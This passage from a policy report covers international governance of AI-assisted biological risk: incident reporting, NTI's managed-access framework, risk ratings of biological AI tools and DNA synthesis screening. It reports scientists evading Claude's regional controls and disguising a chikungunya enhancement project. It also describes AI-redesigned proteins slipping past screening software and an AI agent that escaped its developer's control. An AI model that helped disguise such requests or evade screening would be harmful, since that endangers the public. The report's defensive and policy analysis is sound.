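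The panel can work quickly when it has a clear subject. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face about ten weeks earlier. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI agents and does not discuss biology. But the speed is encouraging, because the BWC's proposed scientific mechanism would take at least a year to answer a question. A short brief on AI-designed viruses would suit the panel, although some members would need to know virology well or consult people who do.

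The first Global Dialogue began in Geneva on 6 July, with the panel's report as its scientific basis. A second is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue themes such as safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and open-source models, but none specific to biology. The chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate binding rules there. The Dialogue lets countries without large AI companies express their views, but it is a poor place to settle a technical question about access to pathogen data.

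### The OECD's reports from companies

The most developed international system for reporting by AI companies is outside the UN. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. The code's first action is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These include the risk that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to make, especially for non-state actors.

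The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and inform the public. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

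The questionnaire helps outsiders compare what companies say they do, but a developer can answer it fully without describing any attempts at misuse. A company might write that it tests its models for biological risks and blocks dangerous requests. Readers would not learn how many requests it blocked, how far the users had got or whether it told anyone. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The framework suits large companies that already publish safety documents, and is less likely to reach a small laboratory that releases a biological AI model.

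### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China have taken a narrower approach. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. They had been discussing a notification system for incidents serious enough to be national security matters, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

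The deal is consistent with American opposition to global governance because it creates no regulator and involves only one other government. It also connects the two countries whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments would have an obvious reason to use the channel if an AI agent escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other.

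Warning another government would be more awkward in a biological case. Suppose an American company blocks a user in China who seems to be planning a terrorist attack. Warning the Chinese government makes sense, because both governments would want to stop the attack. But if the user works for a Chinese military laboratory, the warning would go to the government that Washington suspects and reveal that the company had noticed.

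### Where a report of attempted misuse could go

As of 4 December 2026, no international body was known to receive routine reports of attempts to misuse AI in biology. Several arrangements come close, but governments designed them for other purposes.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Would it cover a blocked attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | States to the Council's committee | Only if a state chose to mention it; the reports describe laws and controls |
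| BWC confidence-building measures | States to one another | No form asks about it |
| International Health Regulations | States to the WHO | Not unless it led to a health event that could spread across borders |
| OECD framework | Companies to the public | No; the questions concern general practice |
| EU AI Act | Companies to the European Commission and national authorities | Usually not; the duty concerns serious incidents, which normally involve actual harm |
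| US–China channel | Two governments to each other | Possibly, if one of them considered it a matter of national security |

Companies can also report threats to the police or security services in their own countries. Some share information about threats with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members don't include governments or independent scientists.

The biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show why this gap matters. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that scientists got around controls on users from blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for a project to engineer mutations in chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that would make it more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Anthropic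 could tell that a military research institute was to do the work, but not whether anyone intended to make a weapon.

The company banned the accounts and published a report without naming the researchers, their institutions or their countries. Volz does not mention anyone notifying a government or international body. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," the American congressman Greg Casar said, according to Common Dreams.

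Resolution 1540 would probably not have applied to the chikungunya project even if its committee had known about it, because a scientist at a military institute normally acts under a state's authority. The BWC does apply to states, so another State Party could ask for consultations under Article V, but it would need to know which country to ask.

### The case for a channel

The main reason for an international channel is that a scientist banned by one company can open an account with a competitor or download an open model. Each developer sees only the requests it receives. One might help with a literature search, another with a DNA sequence and a third with a laboratory protocol, and none of these requests might look alarming alone. Somebody who could compare reports from all three developers would have a better chance of noticing the project.

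Reports would also improve the evidence about risk. Governments now rely heavily on experiments with volunteers and on companies' tests, which measure what people could do with AI. A record of attempts would show what people try, how skilled they are and where they fail. If almost all the people making attempts were trained scientists, for example, checks on laboratories and research funding might deserve more attention than safeguards aimed at novices. The record would still miss attempts that relied on open models.

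Support for incident reporting in general is growing. At the Council's 2026 meeting, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman and Amodei made similar requests. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cited incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a starting point. However, most of this discussion followed the attack on Hugging Face and concerned agents that disobey their developers. A reporting system built for such failures might not cover a model that follows a dangerous user's instructions.

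### Secrecy and liability

Incident reporting in aviation works partly because it is safe to be open about most mistakes. A pilot who describes a near miss helps others avoid one, but a detailed report of biological misuse could teach readers which experiment to attempt and how to disguise a request. Delangue told the Council that companies might have to share full agent traces, the records of everything an agent did. Sharing them could help defenders after a cyberattack, but widely circulating the equivalent for a virus project would be reckless.

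International membership makes secrecy harder. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, described its cases as the work of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" and accused Russia, China and North Korea of continuing to develop such weapons. Anthropic did not conclude that the researchers were developing weapons. A report to all the BWC's members would reach some of the governments responsible if Weber is right, and could spread a false accusation against legitimate scientists if he is wrong.

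Companies also have legal reasons to say little. After an attack, victims' lawyers could use an earlier report as evidence that a company knew its model was helpful to weapon-makers. A researcher who lost a grant because of a mistaken report might also sue. A developer that fears these lawsuits may prefer to close an account without reporting it. The law is still developing in the United States. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has one appendix on legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI and another on liability for the biological risks of AI models.

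American aviation could be a partial model. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses and removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally does not fine people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Governments could give AI companies similar protection for reports made in good faith, while leaving them liable for recklessness. But unlike pilots, who mostly report their own errors, an AI company would be reporting its suspicions about somebody else, so the accused scientist would need a chance to explain the work before the report affected a job or a grant.

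A two-level system would deal with much of the secrecy problem. The developer would send the full details to a national authority with staff who can judge both the biology and the security risk. That authority would send an international body only a summary, covering, for example, the general type of work, the stage it had reached and the method of evasion. The international body would combine the summaries, warn other developers about new methods and publish yearly totals. Governments would separately decide whether to raise a suspected state programme under the BWC.

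Finding a host for the system would be difficult. The Resolution 1540 committee has the clearest link to terrorism, but its members have struggled to agree on a work programme. The BWC's secretariat is too small, and the United States has left the WHO. The OECD already works with the main American developers and could probably start soonest. Neither China nor Russia is a member, however, and China's absence would leave out many leading developers. A modest system among willing countries could still test whether the summaries are useful before anyone tries to persuade other countries to join.

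## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's forum and independent risk ratings of biological AI models

AI developers have no regular seat in the UN bodies that discuss biological risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), best known for its work on nuclear weapons, gave them a seat in its own forum, which has no government mandate.

### How the forum began

NTI's biology programme recommended an international forum on AI and biology in a 2023 report, and then organised it. The forum first met online on 10 and 11 April 2024. According to NTI, more than 25 people attended, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They discussed the forum's scope and structure. One participant remarked that AI's risks, unlike its benefits, would arrive without investment. Participants noted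 that no global platform existed for sharing good practice on the risks of AI in biology, and they wanted countries without advanced AI to take part.

The group is now called the AIxBio Global Forum. It has more than 25 members, and NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the 19 who wanted to make their participation public. They include specialists from India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore, a biosafety researcher from Tianjin University, and James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Only one of the 19, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, works for a developer of leading general-purpose models.

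Technical working groups do most of the detailed work. One deals with biological design tools, and another with new developments, risk assessment and evaluations. They send their results to the full Forum, which can issue statements and recommendations. Teran, a consultant to NTI, reports that more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part in two such groups in one autumn. The Forum also publishes surveys of recent technical progress. Its spring 2026 survey found steady, incremental improvement in protein design, and noted that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier.

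NTI does not name a funder on the Forum's page. One member, Claire Qureshi, is from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grant-maker that has funded related NTI work.

### The 2025 statement

On 17 July 2025, more than 35 experts joined the Forum in publishing NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The list has since grown to 43 signatories, all of whom signed as individuals. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng from Beijing. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory listed as affiliated with a leading AI developer.

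The signatories described three ways AI could increase the danger. It could make an attack easier to carry out, make the worst possible attack more harmful, and weaken defences such as outbreak detection and DNA synthesis screening. They thought that, without sufficient safeguards, designing pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could become feasible "within the next few years". They also listed designing whole viral genomes as something future models might do, two months before the preprint on AI-designed phages appeared.

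The statement is addressed to national governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society, but it asks all five for the same thing, which is to work together on governance, technical safeguards and other ways to promote safety. NTI gave more specific recommendations of its own in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*:

- Governments and private funders should pay for the development of safeguards, following a research agenda.
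- Organisations that fund biology should consider safety and security when they award grants, and work with the Bio Funders Compact, an NTI project for funders.
- Governments should promote good practices through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives, once those practices exist.

None of these recommendations is addressed to AI developers. The commitments that protein designers made the year before placed more demands on developers. A vague text is easier for people from many countries and professions to sign, so the statement is better evidence that its signatories agree about the risk than that they agree about what to do.

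NTI took the statement to the BWC Working Group in Geneva on 13 August 2025. At a 90-minute lunchtime side event, delegates could discuss it with Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation (NTI, *A Call to Action*, 2025). The event had no official role in the treaty negotiations.

### Who should get a dangerous model

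NTI's most practical product is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which works out how managed access, the practice of giving a model only to checked users, might operate. Managed access was one of the two main approaches in NTI's 2024 report, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*. For the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, and discussed a draft at a workshop in September 2025.

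The proposal depends on whether users reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which keeps it on the developer's server, or download it, which puts it beyond the developer's control. Withholding only the weights may not help much, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from the code and training data.

Carter and Butchello therefore set stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it through an API:

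| Risk level | Example | Use through an API | Download of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason for access |
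| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | The same, with a specific project that requires the model |

Suppose a vaccine institute has built a level 4 model that proposes variants of a dangerous virus so that researchers can test whether a vaccine would still work against them. A user who gives only a private email address and cannot explain any link to a relevant group would get no access.

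A virologist at a university in Lagos applies to use the model through the API. The institute first checks her university affiliation and her email address or phone number. It then confirms her identity by video call or from a government document, and looks for publications, conference talks or other signs that she belongs to the scientific community. She explains why she needs the model. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, she has to complete it. Once she has access, the institute can monitor the number and pattern of her requests and ask about anything unusual.

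Six months later, she wants to download the model and fine-tune it on local samples. The institute now asks for her project plan and proof of funding, checks that her university supports or oversees the work, and may call a colleague who knows about the project. Her licence would forbid her to share the model. The institute could also let her work with the weights on a protected server that prevents her from copying them.

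The institute would make all these decisions itself, unless it handed them to a platform that hosts models for several developers. It would also have chosen the risk level. Carter and Butchello recommend getting help from biosecurity experts, but acknowledge that many developers cannot get it. An outside rating would be valuable because a developer that wants its model to be popular has a reason to choose level 2 over level 3.

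Another difficulty is that a model may need a higher rating after its developer has already released it. An untested genome model may start at level 2 and deserve a higher level after a successful experiment, as the phage work arguably showed.

The checks are best at stopping people with no scientific standing. They would do much less to stop a project like the chikungunya one that Anthropic blocked, which had a research institute behind it. For risky orders, suppliers of synthetic DNA often also require signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. A level 4 download could reasonably require the same approval.

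Some companies already use access tiers, partly for commercial reasons. For example, only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights of AlphaFold 3, and everyone else has to use Google DeepMind's server. University laboratories would struggle to pay for the staff, hosting and legal work that access tiers require, and many journals expect authors to publish everything. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly.

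### Where the 3% figure comes from

Advocates of safeguards often cite the claim that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have any. The claim comes from *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, a 2025 article by Villalobos and Atanasov for Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models. They sampled more than 360 models, favouring recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. They counted four kinds of safeguard: filtering of training data, risk evaluations, refusal of harmful requests, and access controls. The most capable models tended to have more of them.

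Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* is a later and much larger count, covering 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% had a documented safeguard, close to the earlier figure, but the sample includes leading LLMs, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models, the share was only 1.4%, or about 17 models. A figure of about 3% therefore overstates how common safeguards are among biological AI models in the narrow sense. The difference between the two counts does not show a trend, because Epoch chose the samples differently.

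Under the newer count's strict definition, a developer must have done something concrete, such as removing dangerous viruses from the training data. Acknowledging in the paper that the model could be misused does not count, nor does giving an assurance that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Epoch used a language model to extract this information from papers, and staff fully reviewed only 72 of the 1,196 entries by hand. They also checked every entry where the language model found a safeguard, but did not check most of the entries where it found none. The count could therefore miss some safeguards, including any that developers did not describe in their papers.

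A bigger problem is that readers can easily overestimate the danger from the 97% figure, because most of the models without safeguards may not need them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also notes that biological tools differ in risk and that many only classify data or check its quality. Under NTI's own framework, a level 1 model should be open to everyone. Epoch also did not assess whether the safeguards work. Neither count measures the number that matters, the share of high-risk models with safeguards that are hard to remove.

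### The risk index

Finding that share requires first deciding which models are high-risk. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to do this in their *Global Risk Index*, published in September 2025.

*Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by one of the RAND researchers, explains how the tools were selected. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues appear to cite the same survey with a slightly lower count.) The researchers shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then picked 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. These fell into eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments.

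The researchers gave each of the 57 a composite score based on what a malicious user could do with it, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. The results were:

| Rating | Tools | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action case by case |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% | None required for now |

Several of the red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Most of the red tools are open source, which is worrying but may partly reflect the scoring method, because tools that are easy to obtain score higher. The 23% figure covers only tools that the researchers had selected as advanced, so it is not an estimate of the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous.

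Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it rated. A public list of the 13 most worrying tools would show anyone who wanted to misuse them which ones to look for. Without the names, though, outside scientists cannot challenge a rating, and a university deciding whether to host a tool cannot look up its rating.

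As of 4 December 2026, only one edition of the index was known to have been published. That is a serious limitation, because most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Software would search the web for new tools and sort them for experts to review. This would keep the ratings current, but most users would still have to take them on trust, because the public would see summaries and only trusted governments would see the detailed ratings. Developers would also get a calculator for assessing their own models, which would suggest safeguards but would not certify that a model is safe.

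### Comparing tests across borders

Ratings depend on tests, and organisations in different countries test models differently. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, with technical input from SecureBio, launched a group to make the results easier to compare. Its participants come from organisations that evaluate models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that an evaluator who sets a model's reasoning effort to "high" may get a different score from one who chooses "max", and that reports do not always mention the setting. A government could then mistake a difference in method for a difference between models. A low score can also be misleading, because it rules out a dangerous ability only if the test could have detected that ability and the evaluator drew out the model's best performance.

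The group plans to produce a common reporting template, shared definitions and a research agenda. It will also run an exercise in which participants use the same finding to decide whether to release a model. If they disagree, the organisers will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different kinds of attacker, or work for organisations that accept different levels of risk. This could help governments, which often hear experts disagree without learning why.

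Participation is by invitation. NTI does not publish the list of members, and nobody may attribute remarks to them. Members may discuss only public information, so the group cannot compare companies' confidential test results. It also cannot certify a model or tell a developer to withhold one.

### The legitimacy of a private convener

No voter or parliament chose NTI to organise this work. NTI decides whom to invite, and governments have no vote on the outcome. The usual reply is that NTI doesn't need the authority of a treaty body because its guidance is not binding. That is convincing for a reporting template but less so for managed access, because NTI wants funders and governments to create incentives for it. A scientist whose grant depended on following the framework would be bound by a rule she had no say in.

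NTI can also point out that its forum has Chinese and American evaluators discussing methods in the same group, while the BWC's members have spent years on wording. Some of the evaluators might not attend if they had to speak for their governments or if their remarks were published. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether one company or country dominates the discussion.

Dependence on donors is a more specific worry. Sentinel Bio paid for the managed access framework and for both of Epoch's counts, so one donor funded both the measurement of missing safeguards and the design of a remedy. Qureshi also belongs to the Forum, signed its statement and contributed to the framework. These ties don't show that the results are biased. Epoch published its method in detail and included the qualifications that make the 3% figure less dramatic. A donor is more likely to influence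 which questions get funded. A funder more worried about older threats, such as theft from laboratories, would have paid for different research.

RAND and NTI held a joint workshop alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Zakaria also contributed to NTI's framework, whose misuse scenarios come from the risk index. RAND's ratings are independent of the developers whose models it rates, but because of these ties, agreement between RAND and NTI should not count as two separate opinions.

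Poorer countries are fairly well represented in the Forum, which has several named members from Africa and India, but much less so in the technical work. All 30 named contributors to the managed access framework work for organisations in the United States or Europe, although the framework would determine what scientists elsewhere can use. Carter and Butchello recognise that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions, and report that several interviewees wanted flexible criteria. They also argue that an API can widen access, because a scientist without powerful computers or programming skills could not run a downloaded model. Both points are fair, but scientists from Lagos or Dhaka should help write the criteria. The same equity problem arises with tiered access to pathogen data, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary,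 treats as the complement to NTI's approach.

The hardest criticism to answer is that NTI lacks power over open models. It cannot recall the red-rated tools that people have already downloaded, and a developer who believes in open science can ignore its advice. Supporters can reply that new models matter most because the field moves quickly. Epoch's data partly support them, since only about 23% of the models in its newer count have downloadable weights. About one in five of all the models counted are fine-tuned versions of an earlier one, so managed access to a few future base models could affect many others. But the most popular base, the protein model ESM-2, has been freely available for years, and most biological AI models are small enough that training a substitute is not very expensive.

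### Signs of adoption

In June 2024, a group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and organisations, became the first to endorse NTI's call for a forum and for safeguards on AI models, in the Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The statement gave NTI some political backing but did not commit any government to a law.

Two practical examples of managed access predate the January 2026 framework. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, has committed to a platform with broad, equitable access to its biological AI tools. In October 2025, Microsoft and IBBIS, which NTI helped to found, announced tiered access to data and software from a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade DNA synthesis screening. Carter and Butchello cite both as precedents. CEPI and IBBIS staff also contributed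 to the framework, so NTI may have learned as much from them as they did from NTI. Neither example is evidence that a developer changed its plans because of NTI's recommendations.

A platform that checks real users would be a better test. In early 2026 Yassif, who works on biological threats at NTI, said the organisation would next define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Such a platform could record how long approval takes, whom it refuses and whether applicants from poorer countries fail the checks more often.

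## IBBIS and international standards for DNA synthesis screening

Managed access cannot control copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but suppliers can still check a design when someone orders the DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from a company, so a design usually has to pass through a supplier before it becomes physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step as the main chokepoint for catching misuse. Checking the order works the same way whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or no model.

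Synthesis screening cannot catch everything. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on new American rules.

### How a supplier checks an order

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the screening process from inside a DNA company. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

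Guidance on customer checks has become more consistent. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) identifies five practices that guidance from 2024 and 2025 agrees on. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and look more closely at any order that contains a sequence of concern. For those orders, they should also confirm that the customer and the planned use are legitimate. The fifth practice concerns resellers and other intermediaries, who may be buying for someone the supplier never deals with. A university that orders the gene for a fluorescent protein would only have to show who it is, while one that orders part of a toxin gene would also have to explain why it wants it. It remains unclear how much checking is enough.

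Suppliers began screening DNA synthesis orders voluntarily. In 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not adequately vetted the buyer. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

Under the honour system, a supplier's statement that it screens orders is weak evidence that it would stop a dangerous one. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test.

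### A foundation in Geneva

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) grew out of an attempt to make screening cheaper. NTI, which also runs the forum on AI and biology, worked with the World Economic Forum to bring together experts from industry, universities, governments and civil society. Yassif explains that they set out to develop screening software that every supplier could use. NTI's *Common Mechanism for DNA Synthesis Screening* (2022) describes plans for a new organisation to serve as the software's "international home".

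IBBIS is now a separate Swiss foundation based in Geneva. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation* lists official register entries from June 2024 onwards. Its executive director, Piers Millett, is a microbiologist and former deputy head of the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, according to NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*. The foundation has a board but no member states, so no government can veto its work.

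The software, the Common Mechanism, is free and open source. IBBIS also provides resources for checking customers. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the software, and Zakaria and colleagues say that IBBIS is based in Switzerland to avoid appearing aligned with one national system. Open code also helps with this because a company in Shanghai or Nairobi can inspect the program before trusting it, although a drawback is that anyone else can inspect it too.

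On 9 December 2025, IBBIS launched its Global DNA Synthesis Map during the BWC Working Group's session in Geneva. Shaw (2025), in *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines*, describes it as the first public overview of the world's DNA suppliers. UNIDIR says that the map and the Common Mechanism together help suppliers screen orders across more than fifty regulatory frameworks, and that such tools could help states carry out Article IV of the BWC. Hardly any country requires screening, so most of these frameworks are presumably other rules that suppliers must follow, such as national lists of controlled pathogens.

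IBBIS's data show that screening is uneven. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. But some companies may screen without advertising it, and the count doesn't account for company size. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the IGSC's members as a majority of the world market. Most synthetic DNA may therefore come from the minority of companies that say they screen.

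Agreeing on what the software should flag is a harder technical job. Dangerous viruses share many stretches of DNA with harmless relatives, and a program that flagged all of them would produce too many false alarms for staff to handle. The British guidance, for example, excludes sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. IBBIS staff are working on a common definition with DNA companies, screening firms and universities (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026, *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*). If suppliers adopt one definition, a customer refused by one company will be less likely to find a competitor with looser rules.

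### The ISO standard

ISO published its standard on synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The standard covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes, while an earlier part of the series covers pieces of up to about 250 bases.

Much of ISO 20688-2 concerns ordinary product quality, such as purity and yield. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the standard also requires suppliers to have a biorisk management system, including procedures for screening sequences and customers. The wording on the sequence check is softer, since producers "should" use a screening mechanism. ISO normally reserves "shall" for firm requirements, so a government that wants to make sequence screening mandatory would do well to say so in its own rules.

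Companies don't have to follow an ISO standard unless a law, funder or customer requires it. A parliament can write the standard into law. A research funder can make it a condition of a grant, so that scientists who buy from a non-compliant supplier risk losing their funding. A large customer can include it in its purchasing rules, so that suppliers must comply or lose its business. California has used purchasing in a similar way, through a 2022 law on gene synthesis suppliers for its public universities and guidance for the University of California on what its campuses buy. The protein designers who promised to order only from suppliers that screen are also using their purchasing to put pressure on suppliers.

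All three routes depend on knowing whether a supplier really screens. Beal and Alexanian (2025) note in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that experts broadly agree that suppliers should screen but have no agreed way to verify that their screening works. A company could keep excellent written procedures and still ship an order it should have refused, so governments that made the standard binding would mostly be rewarding good paperwork unless they also tested the software and staff.

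### Where screening is compulsory

When *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* appeared, shortly after the 2023 update of the American guidance, no country legally required screening. As of 4 December 2026, no known national law in force required every DNA supplier to screen. Zakaria and colleagues class the European Union and New Zealand as "adopters", but neither has yet passed its bill.

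| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 | Who has to screen, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act; Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
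| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, under rules that a regulator would write |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |
| China and India | No national screening policy | Nobody, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI follow the IGSC's protocol |

The new American policy is the strictest of these that a government has adopted. Its main provisions appear in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)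 has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST will also run realistic tests of the software and the suppliers, which addresses the problem that Beal and Alexanian identified. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王. He also doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly.

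The policy could affect suppliers outside the United States. American customers buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to comply to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think American screening requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, but their estimate is for rules that cover the whole American market. The November policy covers only federal grantees, so drug companies, which are among the largest buyers, can mostly ignore it. The estimate of one half is too optimistic until Congress passes one of two bipartisan bills that would extend screening to private customers.

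Under the policy, NIST will maintain its own list of sequences of concern and its own method of identifying them. If these differ from the definition that IBBIS and its partners develop, an international supplier will probably follow NIST, because it could lose customers otherwise. The Common Mechanism would presumably have to pass NIST's verification before a certified supplier could rely on it. IBBIS would remain most useful in countries with no rules of their own, where suppliers are also under the least pressure to adopt its standards.

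### A private warning to the screening companies

In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that the screening software then in use sometimes failed to recognise them. The researchers worked only on computers, so they did not establish whether the redesigned proteins would be harmful.

How the researchers handled the discovery is more relevant to international governance than the finding itself. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023, when they were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They followed the practice of cybersecurity specialists, who keep a newly found weakness secret until those responsible for the software have fixed it. They informed DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers in confidence, and worked with partners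 for ten months on testing methods and improvements to the screening software. They published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements.

About 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got past the improved software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Zakaria and colleagues add that some of the updated programs performed better than others in later tests. Better design tools will keep exposing new weaknesses, so confidential warnings will have to become routine.

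The researchers then had to decide what to do with their data and code. Other scientists would need the material to check the results, but it could also help someone evade screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The compromise was to publish the paper and let IBBIS control access to the sensitive material.

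Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they receive and promise not to disclose that material. The material can become public if the risk subsides. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

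*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling dangerous information. Editors with a similar paper now have a precedent to follow. Participants at the WHO's publishers' meeting had raised the problem of sensitive code only days before, but had not produced a procedure.

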